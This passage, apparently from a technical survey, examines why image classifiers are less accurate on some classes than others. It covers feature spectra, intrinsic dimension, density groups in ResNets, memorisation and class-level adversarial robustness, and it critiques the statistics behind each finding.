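Here $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the class's scores. The numerator is the same for both classes, so their error rates differ only if their standard deviations differ. If the numerator is 2, the error rate is $Q(2)$, or 2.3%, for a class with a standard deviation of 1, and $Q(1)$, or 15.9%, for a class with a standard deviation of 2.

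The spectrum alone does not determine this denominator. If $v_j$ is the eigenvector that belongs to $\lambda_j$, then

$$\lVert\Sigma_y^{1/2}\theta\rVert^2 = \sum_j \lambda_j \langle\theta, v_j\rangle^2$$

so an eigenvalue matters only to the extent that its direction coincides with $\theta$. Take a class with the spectrum 4, 1 and a $\theta$ of length 1. If $\theta$ points along the direction with variance 4, the standard deviation is 2 and the error rate 15.9%. If it points along the other direction, the rate is 2.3%.

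The gap also depends on where the boundary lies. This classifier has no constant like the $b_k$ of a real final layer, so its boundary always passes midway between the class means. Suppose the scores of the compact class centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of the other class on −2 with a standard deviation of 2. Moving the boundary from 0 to two-thirds, closer to the compact class, gives both classes an error rate of 9.1%, the same as their average before the move. Classes with unequal spread can therefore have equal accuracy if the final layer can shift the boundary. But training reduces overall error rather than equalising the two rates, and average error is lowest with the boundary at about 0.34, where the error rate is roughly 5% for the compact class and 12% for the other.

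### When the classifier learns from both classes

The formula treats $\theta$ as fixed, whereas a real classifier learns it from samples of both classes. The paper's main theorem predicts the error rates of the learned classifier. It applies in the limit where the number of training examples $n$ and the number of features $p$ grow in a fixed ratio, and when training minimises a convex loss plus a penalty on large weights. Both classes must have the same principal directions, though their variances along them can differ. In this limit, random differences between training sets average out, and both error rates can be found by solving an optimisation problem with twelve unknowns.

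Kaushik and colleagues used the theorem to study three ways spectra can differ, with equal class sizes and twice as many examples as features. They simulated each case with 1,000 examples and 500 features, averaging over 50 random draws, and the results matched the predictions.

In the scaling case, half of the eigenvalues of class −1 are 2 and half are 0.5, while those of class 1 are $s$ times as large. As $s$ grows, accuracy on class 1 falls a lot. Accuracy on class −1 also falls somewhat, although its features have not changed, because the classifier learns its weights from noisier data.

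One experiment varied the eigenvalues' rate of decay by changing the proportion of large eigenvalues in class 1 while keeping class −1 fixed. Accuracy on both classes was highest when class 1 had no large eigenvalues, but the gap in accuracy was smallest when class 1 had as many as class −1. Making one class more compact can therefore improve accuracy on both classes and still widen the gap.

The last case concerns alignment. Each class has variance 2 in half of the directions and 0.5 in the other half, but the high-variance directions of one class are the low-variance directions of the other. As the means moved further apart along only the directions in which class −1 has the larger variance, accuracy rose for both classes, but faster for class 1. The gap narrowed again only when the separation became very large. Both classes have the same eigenvalues, so no measure based on eigenvalues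 alone could have predicted which class would do better.

### Eleven encoders on ImageNet

Other developers trained all eleven encoders, which include ResNets, vision transformers and several less common designs. Their ImageNet accuracy ranges from 69.8% to 81.9%. On average, accuracy is 97.4% on an encoder's best hundred classes and 44.1% on its worst hundred.

For each encoder, Kaushik and colleagues computed the correlation across the thousand classes between accuracy and the largest eigenvalue, then the second largest, and so on. The strongest of these correlations averaged −0.69 over the encoders. They also fitted a power law to each spectrum, $\lambda_i \approx a\,i^{-b}$. The offset $a$ sets the height of the whole curve, and $b$ sets how fast the eigenvalues fall. Accuracy depended on the height but not on the rate of decay:

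| Encoder | Strongest single eigenvalue | Offset $a$ | Decay rate $b$ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.62 | −0.56 | 0.10 | −0.47 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.63 | −0.63 | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| ViT-B | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.15 | −0.49 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | −0.76 | −0.75 | −0.01 | −0.61 |
| MLP-Mixer | −0.78 | −0.77 | 0.05 | −0.67 |
| Average of all eleven | −0.69 | −0.68 | 0.00 | −0.55 |

The *effective rank* is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i\lambda_i^2$, roughly the number of directions in which a class varies appreciably. It is 1 for a class with eigenvalues 5 and 0, and about 1.3 for one with eigenvalues 3 and 0.5. Kaushik and colleagues count it among the measures that "do not strongly correlate" with accuracy. But its average correlation with accuracy is −0.55, which is still far from zero, so inaccurate classes seem to vary in more directions and by larger amounts.

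These correlations are strong for such a simple measure, but it does not predict a single class's accuracy very precisely. Judging by the averages for its best and worst hundred classes, ResNet-50's class accuracies have a standard deviation of about 15 points. Even the eigenvalue that correlates most strongly with accuracy, at −0.63, would typically give a prediction about 11 points off. Chance variation from having only 50 test images per class explains only a small part of that error.

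The spectra and the accuracies in this analysis come from the same validation images. A single odd image can therefore both widen the spectrum and count as an error, which strengthens the correlation. With fifty images per class, each spectrum also has at most 49 non-zero eigenvalues, while ResNet-50's feature space has 2,048 dimensions. However, using validation images avoids neural collapse, which could have hidden differences in spread between classes in the training features.

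In most of the encoders, the first few eigenvalues do not correlate strongly with accuracy. This is surprising, because they measure the variance in the directions where a class varies most. Perhaps the largest variation within a class often comes from something harmless, such as the background or the angle of view, and runs parallel to the boundaries with other classes. The weak correlation may also explain how the effective rank can correlate with accuracy when the decay rate does not. If hard classes have ordinary leading eigenvalues and larger ones further down, their variance is spread over more directions. The paper gives no correlation for the feature spread $s_c^2$. The leading eigenvalues dominate this sum, which could make it a worse predictor than the eigenvalues further down.

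The correlations with the offset are even stronger on two smaller datasets, averaging −0.82 on CIFAR-10 and −0.72 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. But each dataset has only ten classes, and with so few, a correlation of −0.82 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to −0.96. Averaging over eleven encoders does little to narrow this interval, because they all label the same ten classes.

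### Comparing encoders by their spectra

To compare whole encoders, Kaushik and colleagues define *class bias* as the average accuracy of the best hundred classes minus that of the worst hundred, divided by the overall accuracy. It is (98.4 − 46.9) / 80.9 = 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.86 for ResNet-18. They then sort the classes by a spectral measure, such as the offset, and take the ratio of the hundredth value to the first:

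$$\text{SQS} = \frac{s_{100}}{s_1}$$

This *Spectral Quantile Score* had a correlation of 0.90 with class bias across the eleven encoders. It requires labelled training images but no trained final layer.

The score is an odd choice for measuring imbalance, since it uses only two of the first hundred classes in the list and ignores the other nine hundred. The paper also leaves the sorting order unclear. It sorts the accuracies in descending order and the spectral measure "similarly", which would make the score largest when the hundred widest classes are about equally wide. In ascending order, a high score would mean that the most compact class is much more compact than the hundredth most compact.

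Overall accuracy predicts class bias even better, with a correlation of −0.99 when class bias is calculated from the paper's figures for each encoder. The more accurate encoders have smaller gaps relative to their accuracy. The score's correlation of 0.90 may reflect an encoder's general quality more than its treatment of particular classes. That figure is also imprecise because there are only eleven encoders, several of them closely related. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.97.

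A test on pairs of encoders is more informative, because it compares the same class in both encoders. For each pair, Kaushik and colleagues calculated how much more accurate the first encoder was on each class. They then compared the average of this advantage over all classes with its average over the classes whose training features had a smaller offset in the first encoder than in the second. If compact features go with accuracy, the advantage should be larger on those classes. Among the 110 ordered pairs, it was significantly larger at the 95% level in 98 and at the 99% level in 80. Chance alone would produce five or six positive results at the 95% level. The tests are not independent, since each pair appears in both orders, and they show that there is an effect but not how large it is.

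The comparison also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature in one encoder quadruples all its eigenvalues but need not change any predicted labels. If one encoder has smaller offsets for nearly every class, the selected classes are almost the full set, which leaves little difference for the test to detect. This might explain some of the twelve failures.

### Choosing a different view for each class

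Common image alterations can lower accuracy on some classes while raising it on others, so Kaushik and colleagues asked whether the spectrum could show which alteration suits which class. They made 16 altered versions of ImageNet, with effects such as noise, blur, fog and snow, and passed the training and validation images through the same encoder. For each class, they compared the offset with the accuracy across the 16 versions, and found a statistically significant relationship for 78.9% of the classes.

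They then used the offsets to combine two altered copies of a test image. Take zoom blur and snow:

1. From the training images, find the version in which each class has the smaller offset. This was zoom blur for 623 classes and snow for 377.
2. For a new image, compute the thousand logits twice, once from the blurred copy and once from the snowy one.
3. Build a new list of logits that takes each class's logit from the version chosen for that class, and answer with the class that has the largest.

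The encoder alone scored 65.0% on the blurred images and 65.1% on the snowy ones. The combined logits scored 67.6%, and the gap between classes fell by 3.5%. Over all pairs of alterations, the method beat the average of the two versions by 2.6 points and the worse version by 5.9 points. The paper reports 240 runs, but the procedure treats both versions alike, so only 120 pairs are distinct.

It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the spectra, because two damaged copies of a picture contain more information than one, and averaging their logits would probably also have raised accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues do not report that comparison, or one with classes assigned to versions at random. The practical value is limited, because all eleven encoders score higher than 67.6% on the undamaged pictures.

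### Intrinsic dimension and other measures of shape

Another group of researchers studied how many dimensions a class's features occupy, rather than their variance. The *intrinsic dimension* of a cloud of points describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point gives about twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions. Doubling every feature value changes the eigenvalues but not the intrinsic dimension.

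Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Generalized Biases of DNNs*, used a neighbour-based method to estimate the intrinsic dimension of each class in several standard networks, training each ten times. Classes with a higher dimension had lower accuracy, and the relationship was strongest in the last hidden layer. Training reduced the dimension of the features but barely reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest class dimensions. They also proposed a training penalty that lowers the dimensions and makes them more equal. The penalty uses a simpler estimate of dimension, which is the same as Kaushik and colleagues' effective rank except that it might not subtract the class mean first. The correlation of −0.55 on ImageNet is therefore some independent support for their finding, and it suggests that dimension predicts accuracy less well than the size of the eigenvalues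 does.

Their account of where unequal accuracy arises differs from that of Cui and colleagues. They found that the correlation between dimension and class accuracy was at a low point at the end of the encoder, and took this as consistent with the view that the classifier causes most of a network's preferences. But a weak correlation shows only that dimension predicts accuracy poorly at that point. The classes' features could still differ in other ways, such as overlap.

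Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Bias Formation in Deep Neural Networks*, added two more measures: the curvature of the surface near which a class's features lie, and the number of holes in the cloud those features form. All three measures were negatively correlated with class accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. The paper describes all four datasets as balanced, although Caltech-101 as distributed has about 40 to 800 images per class. It shows the correlations only as bars in a chart. It concludes that complex geometry makes classes harder to recognise, but the correlations don't establish that geometry is the cause.

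The hole count may largely measure spread again. The method counts loops of points that persist over a range of distances longer than a fixed threshold. If the features of one class are twice as far apart as those of another but otherwise the same, every loop lasts twice as long and more pass the threshold. The curvature formula has a different problem. It includes each product of two coordinates twice, so the matrix it needs to invert has no inverse. A standard substitute for the inverse would solve this, and the published code may use one.

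Theory gives a reason to expect dimension to affect accuracy. *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance* (2025) adapts an older theorem to show that the number of examples needed to guarantee a given error bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the class. By that reasoning, a dataset with 500 images in every class can still be imbalanced, because 500 may be plenty for a simple class and far too few for a complex one. However, networks often perform much better than such guarantees require.

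None of these measures accounts for where the other classes are, although a wide class can still be easy to classify if it is far from the others. Kaushik and colleagues compared their offset with an earlier measure based on the volume that a class occupies. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, volume alone had an absolute correlation of 0.54 with class accuracy, and adding the distances between classes raised this to 0.79. The offset reached 0.83 without using the distances, but with ten classes a difference of 0.04 means nothing.

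More recent measures also take the other classes into account. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes training as untangling the clouds of features that belong to different classes. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) measures this untangling with a *critical dimension*, which is lower when the clouds are, on average, easier to separate. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), the effective dimension depends on both the shapes of the clouds and how they line up with one another. These measures are more directly relevant to classification, but they describe a set of classes together, so ranking individual classes would require a version that compares one class with the rest.

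How well geometry predicts accuracy may also differ from class to class. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) separately correlates two local measures of representation geometry with each class's accuracy on images unlike the training data. The geometry predicted accuracy strongly for some classes and much less strongly for others.

### Whether a class is hard for every encoder

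If a class's difficulty depended only on its pictures, every encoder would rank the classes in the same order. Kaushik and colleagues compared the rankings for all 55 pairs of their encoders and found that, on average, 31% of the classes moved by more than 100 places out of 1,000. They call this variability large, but two unrelated rankings would differ by that much for 81% of the classes. Small changes in accuracy can also cause large changes in rank. Class accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, which leaves the middle of the ranking so crowded that two more correct answers out of 50 can move a class by about 100 places. The 31% is therefore compatible with difficulty being mostly the same across encoders.

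The hardest and easiest classes also seem fairly stable across networks. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) compared two networks, a ResNet-50 and EffVit, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Otter and girl were among the five hardest classes for both networks, and motorcycle, road and sunflower were among the five easiest. If the two rankings were unrelated, their five hardest classes would have only 0.25 classes in common on average, and so would their five easiest. Some of the shared difficulty probably comes from the labels, since the hardest classes for one or both networks also included man and boy, which are easy to confuse with each other or with girl.

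*When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (Cole, Yang and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that a class's difficulty can change with the encoder. The researchers used SimCLR, which trains an encoder without labels by making the features of two altered copies of the same picture similar. They trained one encoder on ImageNet and another on pictures from the dataset they were going to test, then fitted a linear classifier to each. The hardest and easiest 5% of classes under one encoder mostly remained hard and easy under the other on Places365, a set of scenes such as beaches and bedrooms, but not on iNat21, which covers 10,000 species of plants, animals and other organisms.

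Part of this contrast is likely to be noise. iNat21 has only ten validation images per species, so a class accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, and species picked for extreme scores will tend to look less extreme under another encoder. The encoders also differed more in quality on iNat21. In a comparison that trained each encoder on a million images, accuracy on iNat21 was 37.3% with ImageNet features and 49.3% with features learned from iNat21 images. On Places365, the equivalent figures were 48.6% and 50.1%. But noise would not favour plants, and the ten species that gained most from the change of encoder were all plants, while ImageNet has far more animals. An encoder's training images can therefore affect which classes are hard.

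The same is true of single images, even for networks trained on the same data. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) found that, for most measures of difficulty, the scores of eight well-chosen images were enough to tell a VGG-16 from a ResNet. The images whose difficulty depended most on the architecture also looked harder than those on which the networks agreed. These differences could cancel out over a class of 50 images, which may be why class rankings are more stable than a few selected images would suggest.

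### What could link spread to accuracy

A wide spread could cause errors by pushing images across a boundary, as in the Gaussian model. It could also result from the network learning a class badly, since training pulls an image's features towards those of its class as the network learns to recognise it. Kaushik and colleagues say they would still like to know how training produces unequal spectra.

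A third possibility is that the images and their labels may cause both the wide spread and the low accuracy. Suppose that 12% of a class's images are mislabelled and belong to a class whose mean is three units away. If the correctly labelled images have a squared spread of 1, the mislabelled ones raise it by $0.12 \times 0.88 \times 3^2$, or 0.95. The squared spread nearly doubles and accuracy drops by up to 12 points, even though the encoder has placed every image with its true class.

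Labels can't be the whole explanation, because the tests on pairs of encoders used the same pictures and labels, and compact features still went with higher accuracy. Stray pictures from a single neighbouring class would all lie in one direction and mainly enlarge one of the leading eigenvalues, so the weak correlation between the first few eigenvalues and accuracy is further evidence against that version of the labelling account. Strays from many classes are harder to rule out, because they would add variance in many directions at once.

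## Two ways in which residual networks represent a class

The class spectrum treats a class as one cloud of feature vectors, with a centre and a variance in each direction, so it does not show whether the vectors form several small clusters with gaps between them. Jamroż and Kurdziel (2022), in *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, fitted each class with a model that allows for clusters, and found two groups of classes with very different feature distributions. They think the classes in one group consist of several tight clusters. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the two groups. They did not test whether one group is easier to recognise than the other.

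### Fitting a density to each class

A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks that each add their output to their input. The path that carries the input past a block is called a *skip connection*. The blocks form four stages. Jamroż and Kurdziel recorded the activations at the end of each stage for every training image and averaged each channel over the whole image. At the fourth stage, these averages form the ordinary feature vector. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-100 and on Mini-ImageNet. They split Mini-ImageNet's 60,000 images at random into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, so both datasets have about 500 training images per class.

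Fitting clusters in 2,048 dimensions takes a lot of computation, so the researchers first reduced the number of dimensions with singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that capture most of the variation. They kept 16 directions for the first two stages and 64 for the last two.

For each class at each stage, they then fitted a mixture of normal distributions:

$$p(h) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, m_k, S_k)$$

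Each component $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ of the images, a mean $m_k$ and a covariance matrix $S_k$. The number of components is not fixed in advance. A sampling procedure repeatedly reassigns images to components, and can create a new component or empty an old one. Jamroż and Kurdziel ran it for 400 passes over the data, discarded the first 320, and kept every fourth pass after that. This gave 20 clusterings per class, whose densities they averaged.

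Finally, they computed the logarithm of this density at each image in the class. A high value means that, under the fitted model, many images of the class lie near that point.

### The low-density and high-density groups

When Jamroż and Kurdziel sorted the classes by mean log-density, the values in the last two stages clustered around two very different levels, with an abrupt jump between them. The log-densities also varied much less from image to image in the high-density classes, typically with a standard deviation about ten times smaller. Both networks showed this on both datasets. The researchers split the classes into two groups at the largest gap between neighbouring classes in the sorted list.

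In the plots for the fourth stage, Jamroż and Kurdziel show mean log-densities between roughly −100 and 0. A range this wide can come from small differences that add up over 64 dimensions. If a cluster becomes 2.7 times narrower in every direction, its log-density rises by about 64.

Jamroż and Kurdziel found that the average distance between two images of the same class was no smaller in the high-density classes, so greater compactness does not seem to explain their density. This distance is nearly a measure of feature spread, since the mean squared distance between two images of a class is twice $s_c^2$.

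They also measured how far each fitted density $p$ is from a normal distribution $q$ with the same mean and the same variance $\sigma_j^2$ along each of the 64 directions, but no correlations. They used the *relative entropy*, which is the average of $\log p - \log q$ over points drawn from $p$. It was far higher for the high-density classes. If a class has high density and an ordinary spread, and its distribution is far from normal, its images may well sit in several tight clusters some distance apart.

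A one-dimensional example shows the reasoning. Suppose that one class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, while the other has half of its images around −1 and half around 1, each half with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| | One broad cluster | Two tight clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean log-density | −1.42 | 0.19 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 1.61 |

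The relative entropy is less independent as evidence than it looks. Because $q$ has the same variances as the class, the definition works out to

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log p] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \ln(2\pi e\,\sigma_j^2)$$

The first term is close to the mean log-density that defined the groups. If two classes have the same variances, the one with higher mean log-density must also have higher relative entropy, by the same amount.

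Shapes other than separate clusters can also give this result. A single normal distribution over two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, has the same relative entropy of 1.61 if the correlation between them is 0.98, because $q$ ignores the correlation. High-density classes could therefore be thin sheets without gaps, lying at an angle to the 64 directions.

Counting the clusters is not a reliable way to decide. Jamroż and Kurdziel mention that the sampler used many more components for high-density classes, but they decline to report the numbers. With enough data, a mixture of this kind converges on the right density but not necessarily on the right number of components. Other mixture models can recover the number, but only if the researcher knows the true shape of a component. For example, it might take five normal distributions to cover a single curved cluster.

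### Memorisation and the long tail

Jamroż and Kurdziel next asked whether the two groups differ in how much the network has to memorise. Their measure comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. The *memorisation score* of a training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{label correct} \mid i \text{ in training set}] - \Pr[\text{label correct} \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

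where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If networks label an image correctly 99% of the time after training on it, and 30% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.69. A typical picture of a bee scores near 0, because the other bees are enough to learn it from.

Measuring this directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training set for about 2,800 networks and out of it for about 1,200, so they could use the same networks to score every image, with standard errors below 0.02. Of the 50,000 images, 18,099 (36%) scored above 0.25.

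Feldman had proposed a reason for this memorisation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). According to his *long-tail hypothesis*, a class consists of many subpopulations, most of them rare, and some have only one image in the training set. The network can't distinguish such an image from a mislabelled one, so it must memorise both to recognise the rare subpopulation later.

Feldman and Zhang tested this by looking for training images that made a large difference to particular test images. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on only one training image. Removing the influential training images lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, and almost all the loss was on those 888 images. Some pairs are artefacts of how the dataset was collected. The strongest influences, above 0.4, nearly always came from near-duplicates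 or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and in most of these the two images merely looked alike.

They also found that most of the memorisation happens in the encoder. When they kept the features of one trained network and refitted only the final layer on random subsets, just 38 training images had scores above 0.25, because the encoder had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class.

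Later work has supported the hypothesis in some settings. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-LT with a penalty that suppresses memorisation failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while its accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. However, that experiment concerns rare classes rather than rare subpopulations within a class. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorised examples may also help a network recognise new combinations of rare features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

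### What changes at the boundary

To compare density with memorisation, Jamroż and Kurdziel sorted all 50,000 training images by log-density and divided them into 50 bins of 1,000. Within the low-density classes, average memorisation fell as density rose, as one would expect if dense regions contain many similar images. Average memorisation rose abruptly at the boundary with the high-density classes, then stayed roughly level.

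For each bin, they also trained a network on the other 49 and measured its F-score, which combines precision and recall, on the bin left out. The F-scores were closely related to the memorisation scores, and were lower for bins with more memorised images. This is a useful check on the calculation but adds little new evidence. Networks label nearly all their training images correctly, so an image's memorisation score is close to one minus the accuracy on that image when it is left out of training.

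Jamroż and Kurdziel interpret the jump as support for the long-tail hypothesis. If a high-density class consists of many small clusters, each cluster has few training images, and the network may have to memorise some of them. However, the jump could also appear if the two groups were equally memorised overall. Suppose that scores in the low-density classes fall from 0.6 for the least dense images to 0.1 for the densest, with an average of 0.35, and that scores in the high-density classes also average 0.35 but are unrelated to density. A plot against density would then fall from 0.6 to 0.1 and jump to 0.35 at the boundary. The jump would come from comparing the most typical images of one group with all the images of the other.

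Jamroż and Kurdziel accordingly claim only more memorisation than among images of intermediate density. The average for each whole group would be a better test. Other researchers could calculate it from the density and memorisation estimates that Jamroż and Kurdziel have published.

The robustness results show a similar jump. Here they used *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If a large enough share of the copies get the same label, the method guarantees that no change to the pixels smaller than some radius $r$ can alter the outcome of the vote. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a winning share of at least $p_A$, the radius is

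$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Jamroż and Kurdziel used $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 noisy copies, so a winning share of 90% gives a radius of about 0.64. They trained a separate smoothed classifier for each bin, again without that bin's images. At the boundary, the average radius and the F-score both dropped abruptly, and the method declined to answer slightly more often.

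The binned comparison has the same problem here as with memorisation. The radius is larger when the vote is more decisive, so it partly measures how easily a network classifies images it has not trained on, as the other two measures do. The radius also applies to whichever label wins the vote, even if that label is wrong.

### Class differences in adversarial robustness

Jamroż and Kurdziel suggest that high-density classes are less robust because a small change to the pixels can move an image out of its tight cluster. But leaving a cluster changes the label only if the image also enters another class's region, so a tight cluster far from other classes could be very robust.

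Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, give more weight to the neighbouring classes. They measured accuracy and robustness class by class on several balanced datasets. On CIFAR-10, cats were the most vulnerable class. The gap was much larger after *adversarial training*, in which the network trains on images altered to cause errors. For a ResNet-56, in percentages and percentage points:

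| Training | Test images | Overall accuracy | Worst class compared with overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 92.9 | about −9 |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 78.9 | about −30 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 48.8 | more than 30 below |

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports the same pattern, with adversarial training favouring the classes that were already easier.

Benz and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to classes with similar features. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracies, and the network mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. The pattern of class accuracies also varied little between architectures. The correlation between two networks' class accuracies, calculated as the cosine between their differences from the average, was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on ImageNet.

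Gaps between classes also appeared in LeNet, an early network without skip connections, on handwritten digits. Such gaps can therefore arise without whatever produces the two density groups in residual networks. The groups might still explain some of the differences in robustness, but Benz and colleagues did not measure densities, and Jamroż and Kurdziel did not report robustness by class.

Which class does worst also depends on the type of disturbance. Cats were the worst class under adversarial attack, but dogs were worst under most natural corruptions, such as frost or coarse pixels. With Gaussian noise, the network labelled many images of other classes as frogs, which gave frogs a very high accuracy. A ranking based on smoothing with Gaussian noise may therefore not hold for other disturbances. *GF-Score* (2026) describes a way to estimate certified robustness for each class of an existing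 network without attacking or retraining it, which would make the comparison with density groups easier.

### How far the fitting method could explain the split

A full covariance matrix in 64 dimensions has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 free entries, and the model fits one matrix for every component. About 500 images are enough for a rough estimate of one matrix, but not of several. If a component has 50 images, they span at most 49 directions, and the variance in the other 15 comes entirely from the model's prior assumptions. Jamroż and Kurdziel took these assumptions from earlier work and describe them as weakly informative.

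They also evaluated the density on the images used to fit it, which favours small components. A component that closely surrounds a few images gives those images a high density even if it would not fit new ones. For a borderline class, the sampler might settle on either a few broad components or many narrow ones, which could make a gradual difference between classes look abrupt. Fitting the model to 400 images and scoring the other 100 would test this, as would repeated runs from different starting points. Even then, the clusters may be weaker or absent in test images, since the features come from training images.

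As a control, Jamroż and Kurdziel applied the same analysis to a plain 8-layer convolutional network, without skip connections, and found no split in any hidden layer. This is the best evidence that the method does not create the split by itself. They conclude that the split is related to the residual architecture, but the plain network also had far fewer layers than a ResNet-50, so the lack of skip connections may not explain the difference. A deeper network without skip connections would be a closer control. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2023) made that kind of comparison for a different property, a regular geometry in the intermediate features of residual networks, and found that it disappeared without the skip connections.

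The absence of a split in the first two stages is harder to interpret, because the analysis used only 16 dimensions for those stages and switched to 64 at the third, where the split first appears. The switch also affects another finding, that the network forms its classes mostly between the second and third stages, for both memorised and typical images. This finding is based on the relative entropy between the densities of different classes, which tends to grow with the number of dimensions. Using 16 dimensions at every stage would show how much of the increase in relative entropy is real.

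Results for other architectures with skip connections are preliminary. Jamroż and Kurdziel adapted a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches without convolutions, to the two smaller datasets. Some deeper layers showed low-density and high-density groups. In other layers, the log-densities varied relatively little within every class. Jamroż and Kurdziel did not measure memorisation or robustness for these networks because of the computation required. Unlike the ResNets, both networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, the source of Mini-ImageNet's pictures.

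### Clusters and feature spread

Kaushik and colleagues found that hard classes tend to spread more widely than easy ones, while Jamroż and Kurdziel found that high-density classes spread about as widely as low-density ones. Both findings can be true because grouping classes by density is different from grouping them by accuracy. Each density group could contain both easy and hard classes, with the hard ones more widely spread. Jamroż and Kurdziel don't give class accuracies for their groups, so their results don't show whether high-density classes are strong or weak.

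Clusters could still help to predict accuracy. In the normal-distribution model of the previous section, a class whose scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has an error rate of 2.3%. Now suppose that the scores form two very tight clusters:

- If half of the images score 1 and half score 3, the mean and standard deviation are unchanged, but there are no errors.
- If nine-tenths score 2.33 and one-tenth score −1, the mean and standard deviation are again 2 and 1, but the error rate is 10%.

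Two classes with the same spectrum can have quite different accuracies, depending on where their clusters lie. Cluster position may explain some of the variation in class accuracy that spread does not.

### Other evidence of subgroups within classes

No one seems to have independently replicated the density groups, but other experiments support the broader idea that networks separate subgroups of a class without labels for them.

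Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, trained residual networks on CIFAR-100 using only its 20 broad labels, each of which covers five of the original classes. They then measured how well the activations separated those five. Networks that separated them better were more accurate on test images, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 when one training setting was varied at a time. A competing family of measures reached at most 0.47. Using only the most selective neuron for each original class gave a correlation of 0.69.

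Jamroż and Kurdziel associate clusters with more memorisation and less robustness, but they compared different classes in the same network, while Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer compared different networks on the same classes. Both results could be true, because a class with many subgroups may be harder to learn, and a network that detects the subgroups may learn it better.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also found that the variance within classes, relative to the whole dataset, fell sharply in the layer just before the final one, but their measures of how well the subgroups separate from one another did not. Neural collapse may therefore shrink the gaps between subgroups without removing them. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, for example, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, trained a network on the five labels until its features appeared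 to have collapsed, and recovered the original ten classes by clustering the small variation that remained. However, each merged class contained two distinct kinds of picture by design, and the subgroups in an ordinary class may be much less distinct.

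## Superclasses in the features and in the mistakes

Networks can separate subgroups within a class without labels for them. They also seem to group whole classes into broader ones, such as dogs or vehicles, although ordinary training labels don't indicate which classes are related. Their errors show this clearly, since they mistake one breed of terrier for another far more often than for a truck. It is harder to establish how the features represent these groups, and there is very little evidence on which groups the features represent well.

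### Class hierarchies and two levels of accuracy

A *superclass* is a broad group of related classes. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each. For example, "people" contains baby, boy, girl, man and woman, and "trees" contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. A Pembroke corgi is a kind of corgi, a corgi is a kind of dog, and the hierarchy continues up through "animal" to "entity", which covers everything. The more general term is a *hypernym* of the more specific one, and the ImageNet classes below any hypernym form a superclass. According to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), "artefact" covers 522 of the thousand classes and "organism" covers 410. The other 68 include volcano and pizza.

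The simplest way to score a network on superclasses is to replace each predicted label with the superclass it belongs to. Here is an invented confusion matrix for four CIFAR-100 classes, with 100 test images each:

| True class | Labelled boy | Labelled girl | Labelled oak | Labelled maple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 52 | 44 | 3 | 1 |
| Girl | 41 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Oak | 1 | 2 | 58 | 39 |
| Maple | 2 | 1 | 35 | 62 |

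Mean class accuracy is only 57%, but 192 of the 200 pictures of people got the label of a person class and 194 of the 200 pictures of trees got the label of a tree class, so superclass accuracy is 96.5%.

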